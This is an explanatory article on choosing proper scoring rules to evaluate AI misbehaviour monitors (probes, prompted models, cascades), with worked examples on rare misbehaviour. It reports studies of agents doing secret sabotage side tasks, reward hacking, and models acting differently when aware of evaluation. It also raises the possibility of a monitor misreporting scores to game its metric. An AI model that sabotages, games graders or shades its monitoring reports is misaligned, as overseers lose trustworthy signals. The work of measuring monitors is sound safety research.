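# Scoring rules and honest uncertainty in AI misbehaviour monitors

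## What a monitor reports and when a metric rewards honesty

A misbehaviour monitor reads what an AI agent has done and scores how likely it is that the agent misbehaved. The agent is typically a language model that uses tools to run commands, edit code and browse the web. It leaves a transcript of its steps, sometimes with its written reasoning. Misbehaviour includes sabotage, cheating on tests and getting round access restrictions. AI monitors are now the main oversight of the agents that developers run inside their own companies, as monika_j and Hobbhahn write in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026). But the *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

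Researchers measure how good a monitor is with a metric, a rule that combines the monitor's scores and the right answers into one number. A monitor does best on some metrics by giving the true probability of misbehaviour, but on others it does as well or better with exaggerated scores, with scores that only rank the transcripts correctly, or with the same score for every transcript.

### Prompts, probes and layers

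The simplest monitor is a language model prompted to read a transcript, look for specified behaviour and return a number. The nonprofit evaluator METR used this approach in *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). Its agents worked on a software task, and some also had a secret side task, such as installing a package with a known security hole. The monitor received the transcript and the main task but not the secret instructions, and returned a probability between 0 and 1 that the run deserved a flag. The prompt in *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* instead uses a scale from 1 to 10, where 1 to 3 means straightforward work and 7 to 10 means strong evidence of deception.

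A language model can also yield a probability without writing one down. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) wanted to identify conversations in which an AI's output could lead to serious harm. They gave a model each conversation with two possible continuations, one calling it high-stakes and one calling it low-stakes, and computed a score from the probability the model assigned to each.

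They mainly studied a different kind of monitor, the activation probe. Activations are the internal numbers a language model computes as it processes text, and a probe is a small classifier that takes them as input. Because the monitored model produces its activations anyway, a probe needs almost no extra compute. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that probes use about a million times less compute than language-model monitors of similar performance. The interpretability company Goodfire has built probes specifically for agents. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model gets a good grade by gaming the grading, and probes that detect it.

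*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on catching users who want help with cyberattacks, describes how a probe computes its score. The simplest version multiplies the activations at each token (a word or piece of a word) by learned weights, averages the results over the whole text, adds a constant, and maps the sum into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights to minimise cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe gives less probability to the correct label. To turn the score into a yes-or-no alarm, the developer compares it with a chosen threshold. The prompted language model in the same paper answers yes or no directly.

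Developers often combine probes with language models. In the cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested, a probe score below a lower threshold means no alarm, a score above an upper threshold means an alarm, and the language model decides the cases in between. The cascade used the language model for less than a tenth of the inputs and still missed fewer attacks than the language model alone. Anthropic has arrived at much the same design, also for misuse by people, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier*. OpenAI uses more layers for its own agents. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists, in order, activation probes, a model that reviews, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and a human response.

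A monitor may output a score, a probability or an alarm. A score between 0 and 1 is easy to mistake for a probability. METR's prompt asked for a probability, but METR treated the answers as scores and set the threshold so that 5% of innocent runs would raise an alarm. For one pairing of monitor and agent, that threshold was 0.12. GPT-4 Turbo, serving as a monitor, answered 0.0 for a run in which the agent had downloaded and run a tool for finding vulnerabilities in Linux. Read as a probability, 0.0 would mean that the run was certainly innocent. McKenzie and colleagues built a cascade that passed cases to the next stage if their scores were closest to the median score, rather than to 0.5, because the probes were imperfectly calibrated.

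Some of the confusion comes from the monitor's instructions. The monitor prompt in *Spilling the Beans* (2025), a paper on teaching models to confess hidden objectives, asks for a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and suggests treating it as the probability that the assistant behaved inappropriately. It also says that 50 means "you have no idea". The two descriptions of the score agree only if half of all transcripts contain misbehaviour. If one in a hundred does, a monitor that finds no evidence either way should answer 1.

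### Rates, calibration and discrimination

Suppose 10,000 transcripts come in, and the available evidence sorts them into three groups. Group A holds 9,000 ordinary-looking transcripts, each with a 0.1% chance of misbehaviour. Group B holds 900 slightly odd ones at 4%, and group C holds 100 that look bad, at 55%. Let the counts come out exactly as expected. Three monitors score them:

| Group | Transcripts | Misbehaving | Honest monitor | Inflated monitor | Constant monitor |
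|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9,000 | 9 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| B | 900 | 36 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| C | 100 | 55 | 0.55 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

The base rate is the share of transcripts that contain misbehaviour, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The other basic rates depend on the threshold for raising an alarm. If the honest monitor raises an alarm above 0.5, it flags only group C. Its detection rate, the share of misbehaving transcripts it flags, is then 55%. Its false-alarm rate, the share of innocent transcripts it flags, is 45 in 9,900, or about 0.45%. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is 55 in 100. Lowering the threshold to 0.02 means group B is flagged too, which raises the detection rate to 91% and the false-alarm rate to 9.2%, and reduces precision to 9.1%.

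All of these figures depend on the threshold and the transcripts as well as the monitor. In AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026), the same monitor missed from 0.2% to 23% of successful attacks, depending on how the testers had generated them.

Calibration and discrimination describe a monitor's scores before any threshold is applied. A monitor is calibrated if, among the transcripts to which it gives a score p, a fraction p misbehave. It discriminates well if misbehaving transcripts get higher scores than innocent ones. The honest monitor in the table is calibrated and separates the groups as well as the evidence allows. The inflated monitor puts the groups in the same order, so it discriminates just as well, but it is badly calibrated. Its scores add up to 1,629 expected cases of misbehaviour, when there are only 100. The constant monitor gives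 every transcript 0.01. Since 1% of them misbehave, it is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help anyone decide which transcripts to read.

In real monitors too, the predictor that discriminates best can be the worst calibrated. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) compared ways of predicting when a language model's handling of a physics problem depends on a shortcut, using 135 families of problems. The predictor that combined the model's activations with other features discriminated best, so anyone choosing on discrimination alone would have picked it. But it also had the worst expected calibration error, which is the average gap between reported and observed frequency over groups of similar scores. Its error was 0.171, against 0.091 for a simpler predictor based on the model's uncertainty. This is a small panel, and physics shortcuts are not sabotage.

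Honesty is a third property, and its definition must also work for a probe, which has no beliefs in any ordinary sense. A report is honest if it equals the best probability available from the monitor's input, meaning the share of misbehaviour among all the transcripts that the monitor cannot tell apart from this one. The honest probability therefore depends on what the monitor can read. When METR let monitors read the reasoning of a GPT-5 agent as well as its actions, the average catch rate rose from 52% to 80%. Two monitors, one with the reasoning and one without, could give quite different probabilities for the same run and both be honest.

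The constant monitor's report of 0.01 is honest if the monitor cannot tell group A from group C, but if it can, it is withholding information. The output is the same in both cases, and a calibration check would pass both.

### What a dishonest score costs

All this matters mainly because people have to decide how far down the sorted list of transcripts to read, and that decision depends on the size of the scores as well as their order.

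Suppose a human review carries a loss of 1 unit, a missed case of misbehaviour carries a loss of 50, and a reviewer always recognises misbehaviour on reading it. If a transcript has probability p of containing misbehaviour, the average loss is 50 × p if it is left unread and 1 if it is read. Reading is worth it when 50 × p is greater than 1, that is, when p is above 0.02.

With the honest monitor, the threshold of 0.02 sends groups B and C to review. That makes 1,000 reviews and 9 missed cases, for a total cost of 1,000 + 9 × 50 = 1,450. The inflated monitor gives even group A a score of 0.09, so the same threshold sends everything to review and the cost is 10,000. The constant monitor's score never exceeds 0.01, so nobody reviews anything, all 100 cases are missed, and the cost is 5,000. At this threshold, the inflated monitor costs twice as much as the constant one, even though it separates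 the groups perfectly and the constant one carries no information.

Moving the threshold is a good repair. At any threshold between 0.09 and 0.80, the inflated monitor sends exactly groups B and C to review, and the cost falls back to 1,450. METR's way of setting thresholds is a version of this repair. But finding the new threshold requires transcripts with known answers, similar to the ones the monitor will meet in use, and the work must be repeated when the costs change. If a missed case costs only 10, the right threshold for a true probability is 1/10, with no further data needed. The honest monitor then sends only group C to review, at a cost of 100 + 45 × 10 = 550. The inflated monitor at 0.1 still sends B and C, at a cost of 1,090.

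A tuned threshold means little by itself. METR chose 0.12 because false alarms came to 5% there. By the same arithmetic, a threshold of 0.12 on true probabilities would imply that catching one case justifies about eight reviews, but METR made no such judgement.

### Who responds to a metric

A metric influences monitors only through whoever, or whatever, acts on it. There are three such parties, and they respond in different ways.

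The training algorithm changes a probe's weights in whatever direction lowers the penalty, regardless of how the scores will be used. If the penalty is lowest at the true probabilities, as it is for cross-entropy, training pushes the scores towards them. How close they get depends on the data. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short texts generalised poorly to long ones, and no choice of penalty makes up for missing training examples.

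Researchers can also end up selecting a monitor with inflated scores when they choose among finished monitors. *Building Black-box Scheming Monitors* tested nine prompts with GPT-4.1, combined the best parts of the top three into a new prompt, and then ran the new prompt and the top three on three different models. It kept the combination of prompt and model with the highest AUROC, which is the chance that a random misbehaving transcript scores higher than a random innocent one. Google's models tended to give higher scores than OpenAI's, but AUROC ignores this difference because it depends only on the order of the scores. The paper counts this as an advantage because the threshold can be chosen later. The selected monitor used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model. Nobody exaggerated scores on purpose, but if one candidate had given true probabilities and another had given inflated scores in a slightly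 better order, the procedure would have kept the inflated one.

This kind of selection can also be automated. Kramár and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, an automated search system, to look for new probe designs that minimised a weighted mix of false alarms and missed attacks. They chose thresholds using a similar weighted error. The same probe can therefore be trained on cross-entropy, which depends on the exact probability it assigns, and then judged by an error rate that depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls.

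The last party is a model that can reason about how it is graded. A prompted monitor is itself a language model and, as monika_j and Hobbhahn point out, often one of the developer's own internal models. Such a model might hedge, which means working out which scores the metric rewards and reporting those instead of what it believes. There is some reason to take this possibility seriously. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises earlier joint work with OpenAI, which found that models behave differently when they are aware of evaluation, and that they can increasingly favour the grader's preferences over the user's instructions as reinforcement learning continues. That work did not study monitors that give probabilities, so it is still a guess that a monitor would adjust its scores in this way.

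Economists call a rule incentive compatible when nobody can gain by misreporting under it. For a monitor, this means that the honest report gets the best metric value attainable from the monitor's input. The condition is the same for all three parties, and many natural-looking metrics fail it. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, the detection rate is 55% for the honest monitor and 91% for the inflated one, so this metric rewards exaggeration. The gap between the average score and the base rate is zero for both the honest monitor and the constant monitor, so a model could conceal group C without getting a worse result. A metric that depends only on the order of the scores gives the honest and inflated monitors the same value. Such a tie does not punish honesty, but it gives none of the three parties a reason to prefer it. A metric is a proper scoring rule if no report has a better expected value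 than the true probability, whatever that probability is. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected value, which rules out ties.

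## How proper scoring rules work and which suit rare misbehaviour

A scoring rule takes a reported probability r and an outcome y and returns a penalty, S(r, y). For a monitor, y is 1 if the transcript contains misbehaviour and 0 if it does not. The metric is the average penalty over many transcripts, so lower is better.

Take all the transcripts that look the same to a monitor, and suppose that a share p of them contain misbehaviour. If the monitor reports r for each of them, its expected penalty is

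p × S(r, 1) + (1 − p) × S(r, 0).

A scoring rule is proper if the expected penalty is lowest at r = p for every p, and strictly proper if it is lowest only there.

Proper scoring rules come from weather forecasting. In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed squared error because he wanted a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play", as Waghmare and Ziegel recount in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025). The statistician I. J. Good proposed the log score two years later, and in 1956 John McCarthy became the first to state the general concept clearly. The forecasting site Good Judgment Open still scores its users with Brier's rule, and Metaculus still uses Good's.

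### Squared, logarithmic and absolute error

The Brier score is the squared difference between report and outcome, (y − r)². A misbehaving transcript costs (1 − r)² and an innocent one costs r², so the expected penalty is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r².

Multiplying out gives p − 2pr + r². Adding and subtracting p² turns this into

(r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term depends only on how uncertain the outcome is given what the monitor can see, so the monitor's report doesn't affect it. The first term is zero at r = p and positive everywhere else, so the honest report is the single best one. Brehmer (2017) gives a more general version of the argument in *Elicitability and its Application in Risk Management*. Expected squared error is lowest when the forecast equals the mean of the quantity being forecast, and any other forecast adds its squared distance from the mean. For a yes-or-no outcome, the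 mean is the probability of a yes.

The log score is −ln r for a misbehaving transcript and −ln(1 − r) for an innocent one. This is the same penalty as the cross-entropy that developers use to train probes. Its expected value is

−p ln r − (1 − p) ln(1 − r).

The slope of this expression as r changes is (r − p) / (r(1 − r)). It is negative when r is below p and positive when r is above p, so the honest report, r = p, is again the only one that minimises the penalty. Any other report adds p ln(p/r) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − r)) to the penalty, an amount statisticians call the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

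Absolute error, |y − r|, resembles the Brier score but is not a proper scoring rule. Its expected value is p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r = p + r(1 − 2p). If p is below one half, 1 − 2p is positive, so increasing r raises the expected error and the best report is 0. If p is above one half, the best report is 1. A monitor that minimises expected absolute error would therefore report a 4% risk as 0 and a 55% risk as 1. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give a similar warning about the linear score, which is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. For a yes-or-no event, the linear score equals 1 minus the absolute error.

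Here are the three metrics applied to the 10,000 transcripts from the previous section, 100 of which contain misbehaviour. The comparison adds a silent monitor, which outputs 0 for every transcript.

| Metric (lower is better) | Honest | Constant (0.01) | Silent (0) | Inflated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0068 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 | 0.0679 |
| Log score | 0.029 | 0.056 | infinite | 0.248 |
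| Absolute error | 0.0137 | 0.0198 | 0.0100 | 0.1561 |

Absolute error ranks the monitor that always reports 0 first. When misbehaviour is rare, nearly every honest probability is below one half, and absolute error favours reporting 0 in all of those cases. It therefore comes close to rewarding a monitor for never flagging misbehaviour.

### The shape behind every proper rule

Squared and logarithmic error are not two lucky finds. Infinitely many proper rules exist, and they share one construction.

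Plot the expected penalty of an honest monitor against p. For the Brier score this is p(1 − p), a dome that starts at 0, rises to 0.25 in the middle and returns to 0. Call the height of the dome H(p). McCarthy and later the statistician Leonard Savage found that every proper rule comes from a dome of this kind, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a rigorous version. Apart from some technical exceptions, a rule is proper exactly when it has the form

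S(r, y) = H(r) + H′(r)(y − r),

where H never bends upwards and H′ is its slope. Putting in H(r) = r(1 − r) gives back (y − r)².

The right-hand side is the straight line that touches the dome at r, the probability the monitor reports. The monitor's expected penalty is the height of that line at the true probability p. Because the dome curves downwards, the line is never below it, so the expected penalty is lowest when the line touches the dome at p, which happens when the monitor reports p. Gneiting and Raftery use rewards instead of penalties, which turns the dome upside down, so their theorem is stated for a convex function.

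If the dome has a straight stretch, the same line touches it all along that stretch, so several reports do equally well and the rule is proper but not strictly proper. The ordinary error rate, with an alarm at 0.5, is an example. Its dome has two straight sides that meet at 0.5, so a monitor gets the same score whether it reports 0.04 or 0.4.

### Adding up the costs of decisions

A second way of describing proper rules is more useful for choosing among them, because it starts from what people do with the scores.

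In the previous section a review cost 1 and a missed case cost 50, so reading a transcript was worthwhile if its probability was above 0.02. Let c stand for that ratio, the cost of a review divided by the cost of a miss, and measure everything in missed cases. An unnecessary review then wastes c. A missed case wastes 1 − c, because the miss costs 1 but catching it would have cost c anyway. A reviewer who takes the scores at face value reads every transcript with r above c, and wastes

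c·1(r > c, y = 0) + (1 − c)·1(r ≤ c, y = 1),

where 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if not. At c = 0.02 the avoidable waste per 10,000 transcripts is 27 missed cases for the honest monitor, 98 for the constant one and 198 for the inflated one.

Each threshold c therefore gives a scoring rule of its own. It is proper, but not strictly, since only the side of c on which r falls makes any difference. Adding up these costs over all thresholds gives the Brier score exactly:

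(y − r)² = 2 ∫₀¹ [c·1(r > c, y = 0) + (1 − c)·1(r ≤ c, y = 1)] dc.

Integrating over the thresholds confirms this. For a transcript without misbehaviour, only thresholds below r add to the penalty, and the integral of 2c from 0 to r is r². For a transcript with misbehaviour, only thresholds from r upwards add to it, and the integral of 2(1 − c) from r to 1 is (1 − r)².

Under mild conditions, every proper rule is a weighted sum of threshold costs, and the rules differ only in the weight they give to each threshold. A rule is strictly proper if every interval of thresholds, however short, has some weight. Shuford, Albert and Massengill studied this kind of representation in 1966, and Mark Schervish generalised it in 1989. *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009) loosely compares it with the way Fourier analysis builds a complicated signal out of simple waves.

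The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, 2. The log score gives threshold c a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), which grows without limit as c approaches 0 or 1. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a paper on combining several probabilities into one, checked the log score's weights numerically. It added up the extra decision losses over all thresholds with these weights, and the total matched the gap in log score to four decimal places.

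This result lets an evaluator estimate a proper score without seeing the monitor's scores. According to *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026), the evaluator only needs to ask whether a score reaches a chosen threshold, because the yes-or-no answer and the true outcome together determine the loss at that threshold. Repeating this at many thresholds gives an unbiased estimate of the proper score. An outside auditor might be able to test a company's monitor this way even if the company revealed only alarms.

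We can also compare forecasters' losses at each threshold before adding them up. In *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023) recommend plotting the average loss against the threshold. The area under this graph, known as a Murphy curve, is the Brier score. If one forecaster's curve is below another's at every threshold, that forecaster is better under every proper rule, however the rule weights the thresholds. If the curves cross, which forecaster scores better can depend on the rule.

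### How the two rules treat small probabilities

Suppose a transcript has a 1% chance of containing misbehaviour and the monitor reports 0. This error raises the expected Brier penalty by (0.01)² = 0.0001, the same amount as reporting 51% when the true probability is 50%. Under the log score, the second error adds 0.0002 to the expected penalty, while the first makes it infinite.

The Brier score barely penalises errors in very low probabilities. If the honest monitor reported 0.01 for group A instead of 0.001 and kept its other scores, its Brier score would get only 1% worse, while its log score would get 21% worse. Yet this error could waste a lot of reviewing. If missing a case were as bad as doing 200 reviews, the threshold for review would be 0.005, and the altered monitor would flag all 9,000 ordinary-looking transcripts. Only 9 of them would be real cases, enough to justify 1,800 reviews.

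The weights explain this. The Brier score puts 1% of its weight on thresholds below 0.01 and 9% on those between 0.01 and 0.1. Half is on thresholds above 0.5, where an unnecessary review does more harm than a missed case of sabotage. The log score gives roughly equal weight to each power of ten: 2.3 for thresholds from 0.001 to 0.01, 2.4 for those from 0.01 to 0.1, and 2.2 for those from 0.1 to 0.5.

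Jewson (2004) argues in *The problem with the Brier score* that meteorologists should give up the Brier score because it can favour forecasts that rule out events that do happen. If an event happens 10% of the time, a forecaster who always says 0% gets an expected Brier score of 0.1, and one who always says 25% gets 0.1125. Lower is better, so the forecaster who rules out the event gets the better score. Jewson calls that forecast "a disaster" and recommends a score based on likelihood, which amounts to the log score.

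Jewson openly appeals to intuition, and whether that intuition is right depends on the probability threshold at which someone acts. A forecast of 0 leads to wrong decisions at thresholds below 0.1, while a forecast of 0.25 leads to wrong decisions at thresholds between 0.1 and 0.25. Someone who acts at 0.2 is therefore better off with the forecast of 0. But a reviewer of AI transcripts who acts at 0.02 is much better off with the forecast of 0.25, so Jewson's complaint holds for that reviewer.

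The log score also has a serious problem, because a single confident mistake can outweigh all the other forecasts. Dimitriadis and colleagues compared four services' forecasts of solar flares. The Korean Space Weather Agency had a better Brier score than Trinity College Dublin, 0.184 against 0.193, but its log score was infinite, against Dublin's 0.587, because at least once it had given a probability of 0 to what then happened. Language models used as monitors make the same mistake. GPT-4 Turbo answered 0.0 for METR's run with the Linux vulnerability tool, which alone would have made its average log score infinite.

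The usual fix is to raise every forecast of 0 to a small floor, but the score then depends heavily on the floor chosen. With a floor of 0.01, the silent monitor gets a log score of 0.056, the same as the constant monitor. Its score is 0.070 with a floor of 0.001 and 0.138 with a floor of one in a million. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020), a study of human forecasters, used the Brier score partly because forecasts of 0 and 1 were common in its data and any adjustment to them would have been hard to justify.

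The economist Reinhard Selten objected to the log score on principle. In a passage quoted by Dimitriadis and colleagues, he wrote that using it implies that "small differences between small probabilities should be taken very seriously", which he found unacceptable. In *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (1998), Selten showed that only the quadratic rule, which is Brier's, has four properties he considered desirable, up to a change of scale. For monitors of rare misbehaviour, though, the value judgement Selten rejected is often correct, because whether anyone should read a class of transcripts depends on whether it is dangerous one time in a hundred or one time in ten thousand.

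There are other arguments for the log score. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, notes that differences in log score can be read directly as bits of information, and recommends always including it. Du's main argument is that the log score depends only on the probability given to what happened, not on the rest of the forecast. This argument doesn't apply to a monitor, because with two outcomes one probability determines the other. The abstract of *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* reports that in many situations the log score is the least affected when the value a forecaster places on points isn't proportional to their number. That could matter for a prompted monitor that is trying to reach a pass mark instead of minimising its average penalty.

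Even the log score penalises overstating a rare risk more than understating it. Calling a 1% risk 10% adds 0.071 to the expected penalty, while calling it 0.1% adds 0.014. Under the Brier score, the first error adds a hundred times as much as the second. Neither rule reflects the judgement that a missed case of sabotage is worse than a wasted review, so anyone who wants the metric to reflect it has to do so through the weights.

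### Thresholds that nobody would use

This question has already come up in medicine. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, consider cancer that has spread to the lymph nodes. Missing it is very harmful, while removing the nodes does fairly little harm, so a good test should miss few cases. They suppose that 20% of patients have the condition and compare two tests. The sensitive test detects 95% of cases but gives a false alarm for half of the healthy patients. The specific test detects 50% of cases and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy patients. The specific test gets the better (lower) Brier score, 0.14 against 0.41.

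Part of that gap comes from treating a yes as a probability of 1 and a no as 0. If we instead set the probability for a yes to the share of positive results that are correct, and for a no to the share of negative results that are wrong, the scores become 0.117 and 0.139. The test that misses half of the cancers still has the better Brier score. The same correction is worth making for any monitor that outputs only alarms.

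Assel and colleagues recommend net benefit instead. At a threshold t it is

(true alarms − false alarms × t/(1 − t)) / all cases.

The factor t/(1 − t) converts false alarms into the same units as true ones. At a threshold of 5% it is 1/19, so 19 unnecessary treatments cancel out one correct one. The sensitive test scores higher on this measure, at 0.169 against 0.098. Assel and Vickers (2025) later reported the same kind of failure for the F score, a popular measure that combines precision and detection rate, in *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently*.

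Two more monitors show that the problem also arises for AI transcripts. The red-flag monitor can recognise only group C, so it reports 0.55 for each of those 100 transcripts and 0.0045 for every other transcript. The screening monitor can recognise only the harmless-looking group A, so it reports 0.001 for each of those 9,000 transcripts and 0.091 for every transcript in groups B and C. Both report honest probabilities, given what they can tell apart.

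| | Red-flag monitor | Screening monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0070 | 0.0092 |
| Log score (lower is better) | 0.0356 | 0.0376 |
| Net benefit at 0.02 (higher is better) | 0.0054 | 0.0072 |
| Total cost if a miss costs 50 reviews | 2,350 | 1,450 |

The red-flag monitor does clearly better than the screening monitor on the Brier score and slightly better on the log score. But if a team counts a miss as equal to 50 reviews, the red-flag monitor's total of misses and reviews is 60% higher. A team that chose the log score because misbehaviour is rare would have seen a smaller gap between the monitors, but would still have picked the wrong one.

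Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) reply to Assel and colleagues in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. They accept that the ordinary Brier score averages over thresholds that no clinician would consider, but they don't think this is a reason to give up averaging. Net benefit belongs to the same family, since it equals π − R/(1 − c), where R is the avoidable loss per case at threshold c and π is the base rate. Net benefit and avoidable loss therefore rank monitors in the same way at any one threshold, but net benefit has no way to deal with a threshold that people know only roughly.

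Their solution is to average the cost over a plausible range of thresholds, from a to b, and ignore the rest. This takes one extra step in the computation. Before scoring, move every report below a up to a and every report above b down to b, an operation called clipping. Then the penalty

(y − clip(r))² − (y − clip(y))²

is twice the sum of the threshold costs between a and b. Dividing it by 2(b − a) gives the average cost. Flores and colleagues leave out the 2 when they state their theorems, though it appears in their proof, and no ranking depends on it. They also give a version for the log score.

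If missing a case is as bad as 20 to 100 reviews, the plausible thresholds run from 0.01 to 0.05. Over this range, the average avoidable loss per transcript is equivalent to 0.0036 missed cases for the screening monitor and 0.0045 for the red-flag monitor, so the bounded score correctly favours the screening monitor. The range has to come from an actual judgement of how bad a missed case is relative to a review, because if it ran up to 0.1, the red-flag monitor would come out ahead again.

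Flores and colleagues tried the method on predictions of breast cancer. Guidelines recommend the preventive drug tamoxifen above a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%, depending on the guideline. A model they had adjusted to work at 2% looked poor on the ordinary Brier score, with 0.0415 against 0.0263 for the alternatives. Averaged over thresholds from 1.66% to 3%, its score was the best, at 0.000545 against 0.000662. When they repeated Assel and colleagues' comparisons, the bounded Brier score gave rankings close to those of net benefit at 5%.

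There are other ways to set the weights besides using a range. *Likelihood-ratio calibration using prior-weighted proper scoring rules* (2013) treats the weights as describing how people will use a detector. Putting all the weight on one threshold represents a single application with known costs, and a smooth curve represents a spectrum of applications. Flores and colleagues prefer a plain interval because practitioners find it hard to justify a curve's extra parameters. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) keeps the cost ratio fixed and averages over possible base rates. That may suit a developer who knows how harmful a missed case would be but not how often the next agent will misbehave.

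Bounded scores do weaken the incentive for honesty, because they are proper but not strictly proper, as Flores and colleagues prove. With a range of 0.01 to 0.05, a monitor can report anything from 0.05 upwards for group C, where the truth is 0.55, without penalty. That includes the inflated monitor's 0.99. This doesn't matter to reviewers who only decide whether to read a transcript, but it might lead to a serious mistake if someone later uses the number to decide whether to shut an agent down.

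Adding a small multiple of the Brier or log score to the bounded score makes honest reporting the only optimal strategy again, because the sum of a proper rule and a strictly proper one is strictly proper. For rare misbehaviour, it is sensible to choose between monitors using a bounded score over the thresholds that reviewers might actually use, and to report the log score alongside it, with its floor stated, as a test of the probabilities themselves.

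### Honest monitors that know little

Properness concerns different reports by the same monitor, so an honest monitor can still score worse than a dishonest one. Suppose a monitor can tell all three groups apart but exaggerates somewhat, reporting 0.005, 0.10 and 0.80 instead of 0.001, 0.04 and 0.55. Its Brier score is 0.0078, where lower is better. The constant monitor is honest if it cannot tell the groups apart, but it scores 0.0099. The exaggerating monitor does better because it can distinguish the groups, though it would do better still if it reported its actual probabilities.

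Waghmare and Ziegel state that, under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability of the outcome given the information it has. The rule cannot supply missing information, so if misbehaviour leaves no trace in what the monitor reads, the monitor can do no better than report the base rate, whatever the choice of weights. A monitor that can recognise group C but conceals this by reporting 0.01 worsens its Brier score by 0.0029, to 0.0099, the same score as a monitor that cannot recognise the group. The next section splits the Brier score into parts, which helps to locate what is missing.

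A monitor's score also depends heavily on the test cases. *PredictaBoard* (2025) notes that always predicting the base rate q earns a Brier score of q(1 − q). At a base rate of 1%, a monitor that can't tell one transcript from another can therefore score 0.0099, which looks impressive. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (Hoessly, 2026) describes three populations in which half of all cases are positive. A perfect forecaster can expect a score of about 0.25, 0.16 or 0 in them, depending on how far the individual risks are from one half. Comparing monitors' scores therefore makes sense only if the monitors were tested on the same transcripts.

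Evaluators often respond by reporting a skill score, the percentage improvement over a baseline. The honest monitor improves on the constant one by 31%. But Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally not proper, even when based on a proper scoring rule. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that, for the Brier score, the gain from hedging becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows, so this is a minor problem in large tests.

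A bigger worry is chance. All these guarantees concern expected scores, and Hoessly stresses that the worse model can win by luck in a finite sample. When misbehaviour is rare, even a large test set contains few of the transcripts that most affect the comparison. In a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from the example, only about 10 would come from group C, which accounts for 95% of the honest monitor's advantage in Brier score over the constant monitor. The constant monitor would score better in roughly one such sample in 25.

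The link between proper scores and decision costs depends on people acting on each transcript separately and taking its score at face value. METR did not take scores at face value when it set its threshold from the false-alarm rate, and Flores and colleagues point out that choosing the best threshold for a badly calibrated model amounts to recalibrating it. The inflated monitor's Brier score of 0.0679 therefore overstates the harm it would do in a team that resets the threshold well. If reviewers can read only a fixed number of transcripts a day, whatever their scores, the decisions are no longer separate. Flores and colleagues recommend ranking metrics for that case, since only the order of the transcripts matters.

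## The Brier decomposition and the reliability diagram

The inflated monitor ranks transcripts as well as the honest one, yet its Brier score is ten times worse. Allan Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) splits the score into three terms, which separate the damage done by wrong numbers from the damage done by missing information:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

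### Deriving the three terms

Murphy's own derivation was long. Siegert (2017), in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a much shorter one that compares three sets of scores for the same transcripts: the scores the monitor reported, recalibrated scores, and the base rate π for every transcript. To recalibrate, replace each reported score with the share of misbehaviour observed among the transcripts that received it. Writing B for the Brier score of each set,

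B(reported) = [B(reported) − B(recalibrated)] − [B(base rate) − B(recalibrated)] + B(base rate).

This would be true of any three numbers. It becomes useful once we work out the brackets. Suppose group k contains a fraction wₖ of the transcripts, the monitor gives them all the score rₖ, and a share mₖ of them misbehave. By the algebra in the previous section, giving the whole group a score r costs an average of (r − mₖ)² + mₖ(1 − mₖ) per transcript. The second part is the same for all three sets of scores, so it cancels in the brackets and leaves

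- reliability = Σ wₖ(rₖ − mₖ)²
- resolution = Σ wₖ(mₖ − π)²
- uncertainty = π(1 − π).

Despite its name, the reliability term is a penalty, so a well-calibrated monitor has a low one. Here are the terms for the 10,000 transcripts, with some rounding in the last digit:

| Monitor | Reliability (lower is better) | Resolution (higher is better) | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | 0.0031 | 0.0099 | 0.0068 |
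| Inflated | 0.0610 | 0.0031 | 0.0099 | 0.0679 |
| Constant (0.01) | 0 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0099 |
| Silent (0) | 0.0001 | 0 | 0.0099 | 0.0100 |

Different people control the three terms. Whoever assembles the test set controls uncertainty, which would be 0.25 for any monitor if half of the transcripts contained misbehaviour.

Reliability depends on the probability a monitor assigns to each group of transcripts, and anyone with enough labelled transcripts can correct it afterwards. Replacing 0.09 with 0.001, 0.80 with 0.04 and 0.99 with 0.55 turns the inflated monitor into the honest one. The weather researchers Zhu and Ebert note that no such statistical correction can improve resolution, which depends on what the monitor can tell apart. Improving resolution requires a better monitor or more informative input, such as the agent's written reasoning.

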